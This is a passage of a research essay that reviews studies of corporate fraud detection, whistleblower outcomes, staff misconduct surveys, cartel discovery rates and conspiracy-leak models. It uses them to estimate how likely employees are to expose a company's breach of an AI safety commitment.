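Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds that management or the board did not reveal (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues think financial rewards explain the difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who brings a qui tam suit, a private lawsuit over fraud against the government, can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government for a large part of their work, so their employees can bring these suits far more often than employees of a software company, for example.

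Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.005). But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the researchers tested three alternative explanations.

Lawsuits against healthcare companies were less often frivolous (37%) than those against other companies (58%), the opposite of what one would expect if large rewards tempted employees to make things up. The researchers count a suit as frivolous if a judge dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. The 37% seems to be a slip, since the draft's own counts (13 of 30) give 43%, but that is still lower than 58%.

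People who work in sensitive, heavily regulated industries might also have stronger consciences, or at least be more used to reporting wrongdoing. However, the researchers found no sign that employees in regulated industries as a whole were more likely to expose fraud.

The third possibility is that healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, so more employees can see what the executives are doing. Employees did expose fraud less often in industries with tall hierarchies, but controlling for hierarchy did not shrink the healthcare gap. The gap was 27 percentage points without controls and 37 with controls for both regulation and hierarchy.

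The individual cases also fit the money explanation. The seven healthcare companies whose frauds employees exposed appear to be Apria, Columbia/HCA, Olsten, Quorum, HealthSouth, PhyCor and Tenet, and employees filed qui tam suits against the first four. If nobody had brought those suits and the four frauds had stayed hidden, employees would have exposed 3 of the remaining 13 cases, or 23%, which is hard to distinguish from 14% with so few cases. But some of those employees might have spoken up without the prospect of a reward, and with only 17 cases, the 41% is itself imprecise and could easily be 25% or 60%. Experiments can better show whether rewards cause people to report.

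For each of the 152 cases, the researchers also listed the ten possible detectors and estimated which traits predicted who exposed the fraud first. A financial reward raised a detector's chance by 23 percentage points, and career benefits raised it by 11.5. Lack of inside information lowered it by 15. The result for money is weaker than it looks, because only short sellers and healthcare employees counted as having a financial reward. The result for inside information disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the costliest frauds, presumably because outsiders investigate harder when a lot is at stake. This is slightly good news for AI pacts, where the stakes might be very high, but it assumes that there is evidence to find outside the company.

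Most cases of fraud against the US government now begin as qui tam suits. According to the law firm WilmerHale, these suits made up 8% of new False Claims Act cases in fiscal year 1987, just after Congress strengthened the law, 79% in 2000 and 82.7% in 2012. These are shares of cases opened, many of which may fail, and the people who file the suits don't have to be employees.

A breach of an AI safety commitment would rarely bring such a reward, because a company that skips a voluntary test has not taken any government money that could be recovered and shared. A reward might be possible if the company had used a false test report to sell a model to a federal agency. For most breaches, though, the 14% from other industries is a better guide than the 41%.

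### What happened to the employees who spoke up

The whistleblowing employee is publicly named in 17 of the cases Dyck and colleagues list. In 14 of those (82%), the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with much reduced responsibilities. One executive, Donald McLendon, appears more than once, and counting him only once lowers the share to about 80%. Some had to leave their industry or their town. Jim Alderson, who reported the hospital company Quorum, moved between five towns in the following ten years. A lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, said his client would never get a job in corporate America again.

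These stories would discourage other employees, and the real risk may be even worse than they suggest. People who expected the harshest treatment probably kept quiet, so those who spoke up probably had relatively little to lose or a lot to gain. However, some of the departures may have had other causes. In 29% of the named cases, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had gone public in revenge for being fired.

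Three successful qui tam cases paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, an average of $46.7 million. The draft attributes both $35 million awards to McLendon, so only two people received the money, and they waited 5 to 10 years for it. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, had a more typical experience. He tried to profit from what he knew by selling the shares short, until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but received only a small consulting contract. He couldn't find another job, had to leave his hometown, and reported threats and a break-in at his home.

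Another common motive was avoiding legal trouble, which seems to have played a part in about a third of the named cases. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, came forward about a fraud he was involved in and still received a 27-month sentence. Employees of an AI company would also lack this motive if the company's breach was not illegal.

The case most like a breach of an AI safety commitment is probably that of George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, a power company that ran nuclear plants. He found misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. He made the cover of *Time*, and his co-workers shunned him. He seems to have been paid to leave, and he later said he wouldn't blow the whistle again.

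Unsurprisingly, many employees hide their names. The draft's introduction gives the proportion as 45%, but its list of cases has 10 unnamed whistleblowers out of 27, so 37% is the figure to use. Someone who wrote to the SEC about Symbol Technologies, a company with thousands of staff, was able to stay anonymous. An employee would find that harder if only three people had seen both versions of a test score.

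The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to make speaking up safer by requiring listed companies to take anonymous complaints about their accounts and giving employees more protection against dismissal. The employee share nevertheless fell afterwards, from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues conclude that the protection had no visible effect. That conclusion seems a little harsh, because auditors were exposing many more frauds by then, which lowers everyone else's share. Without the auditors' cases, the employee share fell only from 20% to 17%, and the second figure is based on five cases, so the data can't rule out a modest benefit.

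They give no reason to expect a large one either. Protecting an employee's current job helps little if the company goes bankrupt or colleagues stop speaking to them, and winning under the act is hard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles retaliation complaints under the act, dismissed about two thirds of them between 2006 and 2016, and about a fifth ended well for the employee.

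### Allegations and enforcement cases

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, started from employees' allegations of financial misdeeds instead of from exposed frauds. They collected the allegations from complaints to OSHA and from the press. Within five days of an allegation becoming public, the company's shares lost an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and 7.3% if the allegation was that the company had manipulated its earnings. This sample presumably includes more weak or mistaken claims than the class actions, which would help explain why the drop is so much smaller than the 20% in the other study.

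These losses give some idea of how much an allegation alone can hurt a company. For a company worth $50 billion, a 2.8% loss is $1.4 billion. But part of any such drop just corrects a price that the false accounts had inflated, and investors may not punish a safety breach in the same way. Some might even be pleased to learn that the company was moving faster than they had thought.

Employees can also make the official penalties heavier. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined all 1,133 actions that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought over false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012. An employee had complained in 145 of them, or 13%. In these cases, companies paid about $77 million more than in similar cases without a whistleblower, their staff paid about $39 million more, and prison sentences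 were almost 22 months longer. The comparison adjusts for the size and seriousness of the fraud as far as possible, but employees may still be more likely to report the worst cases, or those with the best evidence, in ways the data don't capture. A few enormous penalties also strongly affect averages like these.

In terms of the deterrence formulas, this would mean that employees raise the sanction S as well as the detection probability p.

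The evidence on whether whistleblowers speed up enforcement is mixed. In the 2015 study, enforcement took about ten months longer in total when a whistleblower was involved, perhaps because there was more to investigate. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) used 934 allegations made to OSHA and cases from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and found that regulators opened proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower. These findings are compatible, since an inquiry can start sooner and still last longer.

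Neither study shows that employees started the cases. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that the employee came forward before the regulator's first known inquiry in only 13 of the 148 whistleblower cases in the later research. At face value, this means that employees mostly help to prove wrongdoing somebody else has already noticed, and their effect on p is much smaller than the number of whistleblowers suggests.

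The true number is probably higher than 13, because people complain to OSHA about retaliation, which comes after an employee has spoken up. An engineer might warn the SEC in January, lose her job in June and file her complaint in August, months after her warning started the inquiry. If that warning was confidential, researchers would see only the complaint and conclude that she came forward after the inquiry began.

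Even an early warning exposes fraud only if somebody acts on it. Call and colleagues mention a whistleblower who told the SEC about Bernie Madoff's investment fraud five times, beginning in May 2000, and got no response until it was far too late.

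## Estimates of fraud that is never detected

The chance that employees expose a given fraud depends on how many frauds nobody exposes, and a list of exposed cases can't supply that number, however complete it is. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, gives a simple illustration (GAAP is the set of accounting rules that American companies follow). Each year about 4% of the companies on the two main US stock exchanges correct earnings they have already published. Perhaps every company misstates its earnings and 4% get caught. Or perhaps only 4% misstate them and all of those get caught. Both cases, and everything in between, produce the same list, because

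share of companies caught = share committing fraud × detection probability

and only the left-hand side is visible. Collecting more cases makes the 4% more precise but says nothing about how to split it.

*Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), which trains software to spot fraudulent companies, reports that only 2.2% of the frauds regulators eventually announced were still undetected after eight years. It therefore treats a company with no known fraud for at least eight years as clean. But the 2.2% excludes frauds that regulators never find, so it could be the same whether they find every fraud or one in fifty.

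Better statistics alone don't solve the problem. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on artificial data in which a third of the fraudulent firms had escaped detection. The method was good at identifying suspicious firms, but the data provided almost no information about how many had escaped. The model's initial assumption about that share averaged 24%, and its estimate after using the data was 23%.

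An estimate therefore needs something extra, such as an assumption about how offenders behave or an event that made detection much more likely at some companies than at others.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the fall of Arthur Andersen as such an event. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems before signing the accounts. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds.

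The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny that followed could not have influenced the decision to commit these frauds.

The estimate rests on two assumptions:

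1. Fraud was equally common in both groups before the scandal.
2. The scrutiny exposed all of the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

Suppose that 10% of the companies in each group were hiding a fraud. Under the second assumption, fraud comes to light at 10% of the former Andersen clients. If it comes to light at only 3.3% of the other companies, the normal detection probability is 3.3/10, or 33%. The true amount of fraud cancels out, so nobody needs to know it:

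detection probability = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

The second assumption is surely too strong, so the ratio is an upper bound on the normal detection probability, provided that the first assumption holds. For example, if the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at the former clients, a ratio of 0.33 would mean a normal detection probability of 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26.

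Dyck and colleagues calculated it for four kinds of misconduct. The counts below follow from their totals and ratios.

| Kind of case | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor revealed | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restatements (corrections of published accounts) | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud at large | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
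| SEC enforcement releases | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time for the enforcement releases (SEC notices about accounting cases) and less than 3% of the time for the other three.

The researchers' best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), pools the auditor-detected frauds and the restatements. They left out the other two kinds because the second assumption is least plausible for them. The wider class of securities fraud includes cases like that of the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that its profits depended on price fixing. A new auditor going through the books would be unlikely to notice that. The SEC had little reason to pursue cases connected with an audit firm that no longer existed. Pooling all four kinds gives 0.38.

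Restatements outnumber frauds detected by auditors eight to one, so the 0.33 figure mostly measures how often companies correct false accounts. The study excludes clerical errors but can't show that anyone intended to deceive.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by 0.33, the estimated probability that fraud is detected, gives the study's main estimate that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud each year (interval 7% to 14%). Dividing instead by 0.47, the estimate for securities fraud specifically, gives 7%. In the 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues estimated that the detection probability was one quarter and that one in seven companies was engaged in fraud.

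### Were Andersen's clients more fraudulent than others?

Andersen may have been a bad auditor that attracted bad clients. If so, more fraud came to light at its former clients partly because there was more to find, and the normal detection probability is higher than the ratio of 0.33. It would be 0.40 if these clients committed fraud 20% more often than other companies, and 0.50 if they did so 50% more often.

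Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, four of which count known misconduct. Andersen's clients had slightly lower rates on three of those four, such as securities fraud, at 7.0% of companies against 8.5%. They had a higher rate on the fourth, restatements, at 16.4% against 13.7%. That gap could easily be chance, but if it reflected a real difference in misconduct, the estimate for restatements would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

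Counts of known misconduct are a poor test here, because a lax auditor's clients could commit more fraud and get caught less often. The other four measures are more useful because they don't depend on anyone having caught the manipulation. They come from two formulas that accounting researchers apply to a company's published figures to judge whether it is likely to be manipulating them. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on either formula, but one of the formulas flags about 60% of all large companies as probable manipulators, so it can only roughly distinguish the two groups.

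The researchers also repeated the comparison for frauds that came to light in 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded. If Andersen's clients were simply worse companies, they should still have stood out. They didn't for enforcement releases and restatements, where the ratios were 0.98 and 1.12. The ratio for securities fraud was 0.63. With only 53 cases, a ratio that far from 1 could be due to chance, but it leaves some doubt about the original ratio of 0.47.

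Industry is a bigger problem for the estimate for auditor-detected fraud, which doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. Four of the seven cases at former Andersen clients were in that industry, compared with one of the 14 at other companies. The estimate for restatements hardly moves, from 0.34 to 0.36, and it stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry, region or large state the researchers drop. Among smaller companies it is 0.42. So the best estimate is fairly robust, mainly because it depends mostly on the restatements.

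Two further problems could make the ratio too low. First, a nervous new auditor may have insisted on restating accounts that another would have passed, which would add to the misconduct detected at the former Andersen clients. Second, the dates may be wrong. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* warns that the standard lists of class actions and SEC releases often record the first revelation of a case too late, which could move some cases into the study's window. Late dates would distort the ratio only if they affected one group more than the other.

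### Is one third a lifetime figure?

Dyck and colleagues conclude that only one third of corporate fraud is ever detected. But their ratio measures the share of frauds still hidden at the end of November 2001 that came to light in the next 25 months, so it excludes frauds exposed before or after that period. If that rate held, about 18% of the frauds still hidden would come to light each year, and more than 60% of the original group would be exposed within five years.

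The comparison for 2004 to 2006 is some evidence against this. Under the study's assumptions, Andersen's former clients had no old frauds left by then, while the other companies still had two thirds of theirs. If many of those had later surfaced, the other companies should have had clearly more exposed misconduct than the former clients. They had 12% more restatements, which could be due to chance, and no more of any other type of exposed misconduct. The test is weaker if most of the misconduct exposed in those years was new. One third is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of frauds ever detected, but the data don't establish that it is an upper bound.

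### Models of cheating and getting caught

Other researchers have tried to separate fraud from detection with a statistical model. In a widely used version that Wang published in 2013, one equation predicts which companies cheat and another predicts which cheats get caught. The method needs at least one characteristic that affects only cheating and one that affects only detection. The second works a little like the Andersen scandal, because any difference it makes to known fraud must come from detection.

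Such characteristics are hard to find, which is the method's weakness. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, also object to the way Wang's model combines the two equations, which they say "would seem to defy justification". Wang's model was more accurate than their own method on data they simulated to fit it exactly, but nobody can check whether real data fit it.

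Hahn and colleagues use the data to estimate the share of companies caught. They state openly that the data can't settle the detection probability, so they put in their own beliefs about it and see how their estimate of total misconduct changes with those beliefs. According to Dyck and colleagues, a later version of this work put accounting misconduct at 15% of companies. That is close to Dyck and colleagues' own estimate of 10%, but it doesn't independently support a detection probability of one third, because the detection probability was an input.

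Zakolyukina estimates the chance of detection from a model of chief executives' incentives. In the model, a chief executive gains by leaving the company while false earnings are inflating its share price, but risks losing the job and part of their retirement wealth if the company has to restate. Zakolyukina then looks for the detection probability and penalty that would lead such executives to produce the restatements companies actually made between 2003 and 2010. The estimated chance of detection is 2.95% per year, or 13.9% over five years. At that rate, the cumulative chance would take more than 13 years to reach one third. The model also implies that 60% of chief executives misstate earnings at least once. These estimates are only as reliable as the model, which is a poor fit for chief executives who are honest for reasons other than fear of a penalty.

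The lowest estimate of how often fraud is caught comes from *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020). It used a model trained on companies that regulators had punished to estimate how many others were doing something punishable. The results imply that 22.3% of listed companies are misrepresenting their finances in an average year, and that regulators eventually sanction only 3.5% of those that start. Like the one third, the 3.5% is a lifetime figure, but it counts only official punishment, so it excludes companies that a newspaper exposes but no regulator sanctions. The method may also count honest companies that resemble guilty ones.

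The estimates in these studies differ by a factor of about ten, although much of the difference comes from how the studies define misconduct and detection. None of the estimates suggests that most misconduct is detected.

### Cartels

Price-fixing cartels may resemble a secret breach of a safety pact more closely than accounting fraud does. Several people in each company know about the agreement and keep it secret for the company's benefit, while customers see only the resulting prices.

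The best-known estimate, from *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991), is that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a cartel in a given year. The estimate is based on how long known cartels lasted. If these cartels end at a constant rate and last six to seven years on average, about 15% must end each year. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) reports that the same method gives about 13% for the European Union, and finds 10.7% for Spain. It also cites Park and colleagues, who used a different method and estimated the yearly chance of punishment in the United States at between 9% and 23%.

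People often quote the American figure as if only 13% to 17% of cartels ever got caught. It is a yearly rate, and a 15% chance per year adds up to 56% over five years. But that calculation may be just as misleading, as Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, explain. A cartel can also end because its members fall out, and the length of known cartels shows only how quickly cartels end for either reason. Two invented cases, each with 15% of cartels ending every year, show how much this matters:

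- No cartel collapses by itself, and the authorities find 15% of them each year. In the end they find every cartel.
- About 14% collapse each year, and the authorities find 1%. In the end they find about 7% of all cartels.

The cartels on record would have the same average length in both cases. So the 15% is at best an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery, and it can't be used to estimate the share of cartels that are never discovered. Harrington admits he made this mistake in earlier work. Harrington and Wei estimate a 17% yearly chance that a cartel either collapses or is discovered, and they don't try to separate the two.

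Ormosi's *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) applies a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many of the next catch are marked. Here the marked animals are companies convicted of price fixing, and how often they are caught again indicates how likely detection is. The resulting estimate is that authorities discover less than a fifth of the companies that join cartels. The method depends on convicted companies returning to price fixing, and it cannot distinguish a company that has reformed from one that has become better at hiding.

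Cartel research therefore suggests that at most perhaps 10% to 20% of cartels are discovered each year. It provides much weaker evidence on how many are ever found. None of these estimates measures how often the discovery started with an employee.

### The chance that an employee exposes a fraud

Multiplying the detection probability by the two employee shares from the whistleblower study by Dyck and colleagues, 12% of all cases and 17% of those that the company didn't reveal itself, gives

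0.33 × 0.12 ≈ 4%

0.33 × 0.17 ≈ 6%

So employees publicly expose roughly one corporate fraud in 20. The 4% figure is the more consistent of the two, because the one third includes frauds that companies disclosed themselves.

The statistical uncertainty in the 0.33 alone widens the range to between 3% and 8%. Confidence intervals don't account for a mismatch between the two studies. The 0.33 comes from a study of how much misconduct comes to light, which draws mostly on restatements, while the whistleblower study covers who first exposed the frauds behind large shareholder lawsuits. Nobody knows what share of the restatements began with an employee. The 0.33 is also based on a smaller group of frauds that auditors revealed, for which auditors get most of the credit by definition. For the kind of lawsuit in the whistleblower study, the matching detection probability is arguably 0.47, which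 would give estimates of 6% and 8%.

Some of the missing information would raise the estimate. It would be about 8% using the 24% guess, which allows for hidden tips. Neither study counts frauds that employees stopped early, though stopping a violation early might be the best possible outcome for a safety pact.

Other considerations lower the estimate. If the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients missed a good part of their fraud, the detection probability is below one third and every figure here falls in proportion. If the probability of detection over five years is 13.9%, as Zakolyukina estimates, and employees account for 12% of detections, they would expose fewer than 2% of misstatements in that time. Only fairly extreme assumptions would put the figure above 10%.

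Employees therefore have only a modest effect on how much fraud is detected. If they exposed twice as many frauds and everything else stayed the same, the detection probability would rise from 33% to about 37%. The scrutiny that followed Andersen's collapse roughly tripled the rate of exposure at its former clients. Some of that increase may have come from employees who were now being questioned, but much of it probably came from new auditors who would share the blame for anything they missed. The external evaluators in the White House accord could have a similar effect if they had similar motives and enough records to examine.

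## Investigators' files and staff surveys: how long wrongdoing lasts and how many witnesses report it

Lists of lawsuits and enforcement cases contain little information about how long a fraud had been running or the colleagues who knew and kept quiet. Investigators usually know how long it had been running because they reconstruct a case from its beginning. The main source on colleagues who kept quiet is surveys that ask staff what wrongdoing they have seen and what they did about it.

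### Who tips off the employer

The largest collection of investigators' cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), certified examiners described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips brought 43% of these frauds to light, and 55% of the tips came from employees. The employee share is therefore

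0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 24%

Another 14% of the tips were anonymous. If employees sent all of those too, their share would be about 30%.

Even 24% is well above the 17% of frauds at large American companies that employees exposed, mainly because the frauds differ in kind. ACFE studies *occupational fraud*, in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Theft or misuse of the employer's assets occurred in 90% of the cases and false accounts in only 6%, so nearly all of this is fraud against the firm, which the firm wants to hear about. The median loss was $104,000, far too little to cause a shareholder lawsuit.

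Investigators also hear about internal tips that never reach the press. Many whistleblowers in ACFE's cases told someone they worked with instead of using a hotline, most often their direct supervisor (32%).

The 24% is a poor guide to breaches of a safety pact, because a fraud counts as detected once the employer knows about it. When the company is responsible for the breach, a tip to a supervisor doesn't expose it. After the frauds were discovered, somebody alerted law enforcement in 27% of cases and the media in 1%. The cases also aren't a random sample, since examiners chose to submit them.

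Internal audit found 15% of the frauds and management review found 13%. External audits found at most 3%, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited. This low share partly reflects what external auditors are hired to do. They check whether accounts could mislead investors, so they have little reason to notice a missing $104,000.

ACFE also reports that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received fraud awareness training. Because 67% of the organisations trained their employees, trained staff would have sent about two thirds of the tips even if the training had no effect. ACFE concludes from the 71% to 29% split that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip, but that ratio mostly reflects how common training is.

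### How long frauds last before discovery

The examiners also recorded how long each fraud had lasted:

| Kind of case | Median detection lag in months |
|---|---|
| All cases | 12 |
| Frauds by ordinary staff | 8 |
| Frauds by managers | 14 |
| Frauds by owners and executives | 23 |
| Financial statement fraud | 24 |
| Organisations with a formal reporting channel | 11 |
| Organisations without one | 17 |

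The deterrence formulas assume a constant hazard rate, and the durations of all the frauds are close to what one would produce. With a median of 12 months, that rate would be about 0.058 per month, and 29% of the frauds would come to light within six months, 75% within two years and 97% within five years. The actual figures are 33%, 78% and 95%.

The relevant comparisons for a safety breach ordered by executives are fraud by executives and financial statement fraud, which each took about two years to detect. Executives can override controls that would stop a clerk, and subordinates who want to report an executive have to go over that person's head. Examiners named poor "tone at the top" as the main weakness in a fifth of the executive cases. Financial statement fraud is relevant because, like a safety breach, it usually benefits the company.

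Even two years may be too short. If an executive steals from the company, fellow directors and owners would want to stop it. But if the entire leadership wants to break a safety commitment, nobody with power inside the company has a motive to stop it.

The lags also leave out undiscovered frauds. An executive fraud that began in 2015 and is still secret would lengthen the typical lag, but no examiner has a file on it. Suppose that one third of executive frauds ever come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for corporate fraud in general. Half of that third come to light within 23 months, so a given fraud has only a 17% chance of being exposed by then. Assuming a constant hazard rate among the frauds that eventually come to light, the chance of exposure within the first year is about 10%. Recorded lags may be too short even for discovered frauds, because an examiner can trace a scheme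 only as far back as the evidence goes, and in 19% of cases the perpetrators had destroyed or withheld physical documents.

Organisations with a reporting channel detected wrongdoing six months sooner than those without one (11 months against 17). This difference probably reflects how well the organisations are run as well as the effect of the hotline, and the data can't separate the two. Of the 18 controls that ACFE examined, 17 were associated with faster detection, including a code of conduct (12 months against 18), which is unlikely to save half a year by itself. Organisations that have one control tend to have the others. Of those with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones.

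### What staff see and what they report

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a membership organisation, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year. Of those, 72% had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

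The latest American figures, from ECI (2025), come from a survey of more than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies in 2023. Of these employees, 46% had seen misconduct, and 64% of the witnesses had reported it, down from 75% in 2017. Of those who reported, 49% said they faced retaliation. At these rates, in a company with 1,000 employees, 460 would see misconduct in a year, about 290 would report it and about 140 would believe they faced retaliation for reporting.

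These figures probably differ from the estimate that employees expose only about one corporate fraud in 20 mostly because ECI defines misconduct and reporting more broadly. It asks about 26 types of misconduct, includes any breach of the organisation's own standards, however minor, and counts telling the boss as a report. The global survey has no figure for reports made outside the company, which is the number that matters most for a safety pact.

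Company records suggest that few of the reports people describe in surveys are formally recorded. In 2024, about 4,000 organisations with nearly 70 million employees logged 2.15 million internal reports, or about 31 per 1,000 employees, according to the *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) by NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. That is roughly a tenth of the rate implied by ECI's American figures. The other nine tenths could be conversations that nobody wrote down, or people may wrongly remember speaking up. Reports to regulators and journalists must be much rarer, or there would be far more public cases.

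Other surveys give quite different answers:

- The Institute of Business Ethics asked over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, and only 25% were aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). ECI's global figure of 65% may be so much higher because a list of 26 types reminds people of things they would otherwise not mention.
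- Half of the employees who witness misconduct don't report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies.
- Even ECI's own figures shift. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) gave an American reporting rate of 69%, whereas the 2025 release gives 75% for 2017. ECI has since changed its questions, and the later figure covers only for-profit companies.

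People are also bad at predicting whether they would report. In Ethisphere's 2024 survey, as EY describes it, 93% of employees said they would report misconduct if they saw it, but only 50% of those who had seen it had reported it. A poll in which AI researchers say they would expose a broken safety promise is therefore weak evidence that they would.

Retaliation is also self-reported, and an employee who gets a poor review after complaining may not know whether the complaint caused it. But colleagues deciding whether to speak up will draw the same conclusions from the same events. ECI's earlier research found that retaliation typically starts within three weeks of a report. The surveys may miss the worst cases because ECI questions only people who are employed, which excludes anyone who was fired for reporting and hasn't found another job.

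Seniority doesn't seem to make people more willing to speak up. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said that in the past two years they had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves, compared with 19% of employees. Directors may come across more misconduct, so they may not report a smaller share of what they see. Still, the result is discouraging for the White House accord, which relies on a board committee.

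### From one witness to many

All of these surveys measure the share of witnesses who report wrongdoing, not the share of incidents that someone reports. If ten people see the same fraud and one reports it, the rate is 10%, even though the fraud has been reported. A low rate could therefore mean a high chance of exposure.

Suppose that n employees know about a breach, and each of them independently reports it to outsiders with probability q. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is

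1 − (1 − q)^n

| Number of witnesses | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 14 | 13% | 51% | 77% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

If q, the chance that any one witness exposes the wrongdoing, is 5%, fourteen witnesses make exposure slightly more likely than not. A false test score that only three people can recognise has a 14% chance of exposure, while an oversized training run that fifty people understand has a 92% chance. On this view, a safety pact should cover activities that many employees can see, and companies should make sure that many employees know what they promised.

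Nobody has measured q for reports to outsiders, but we can estimate it roughly from earlier figures. If employees expose 5% of corporate frauds, and a typical fraud has fourteen witnesses who act independently, q would be less than 0.4%. Fourteen is a guess, but any number near it implies that very few witnesses are willing to go outside the company, or that they don't act independently, and probably both.

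### Why witnesses don't act independently

**Shared fear.** Witnesses at the same company have the same managers, have signed similar contracts and remember what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose q still averages 5%, but everyone at half of companies is too frightened to report, and each witness at the other half has a 10% chance of reporting. Fourteen witnesses then have a 39% chance of exposing a breach instead of 51%. With fifty witnesses, the chance is just under 50% instead of 92%, and adding more witnesses can't raise it above 50%.

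Fair Play Talks describes a law firm's survey which found that fear of the consequences would stop a third of American employees from reporting misconduct. This fear is probably concentrated in particular companies, which leaves fewer colleagues there who would report instead. Managers considering a breach will have some idea whether their company is one of these, so the companies most tempted to break a promise may be those whose staff are least likely to report it.

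**Waiting for others.** Reporting is costly for the person who does it, but everyone who wanted the breach exposed benefits. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Say that exposure is worth v to each witness, whoever brings it about, and that reporting costs the reporter c. A witness who reports gets v − c for certain. One who keeps quiet gets v if at least one of the other n − 1 witnesses reports. If each of the others keeps quiet with probability s, the two options are equally attractive when

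s^(n−1) = c/v

If the cost of reporting is half the value v, two witnesses each report with a probability of 50%, and the chance of exposure is 75%. With fourteen witnesses, each reports with a probability of 5%, and the chance of exposure is 53%, falling to 51% with fifty. More witnesses make exposure slightly less likely in this model because each relies more on the rest. If the cost is greater than v, nobody reports, however many witnesses there are.

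The model leaves out conversations between employees. Colleagues who trust one another can agree to go to a regulator together, which spreads the risk and makes their story more credible. But they first have to find out who else is worried without alerting their managers.

The formula should count only people who can recognise the breach. If 200 engineers work on an oversized training run that the company has split into pieces, perhaps only three of them see the total and so know there is something to report. With q at 5%, the chance of exposure is then 14%, whereas 200 witnesses would make it almost certain.

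ACFE's cases also cast some doubt on the idea that secrets come out sooner when more people share them. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more committed it. But accomplices differ from other witnesses because they would incriminate themselves by talking. The larger groups also caused far greater losses and may have planned more carefully, which could hide a real effect of group size.

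### Leaks from large conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate a leak rate per person from real secrets comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether, for example, 411,000 NASA employees could have kept quiet about a faked moon landing. The model adds time to the many-witness formula. If each of N people leaks with probability r per year, the chance of exposure within t years is

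1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Grimes estimated r from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. The calculation assumes that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
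|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

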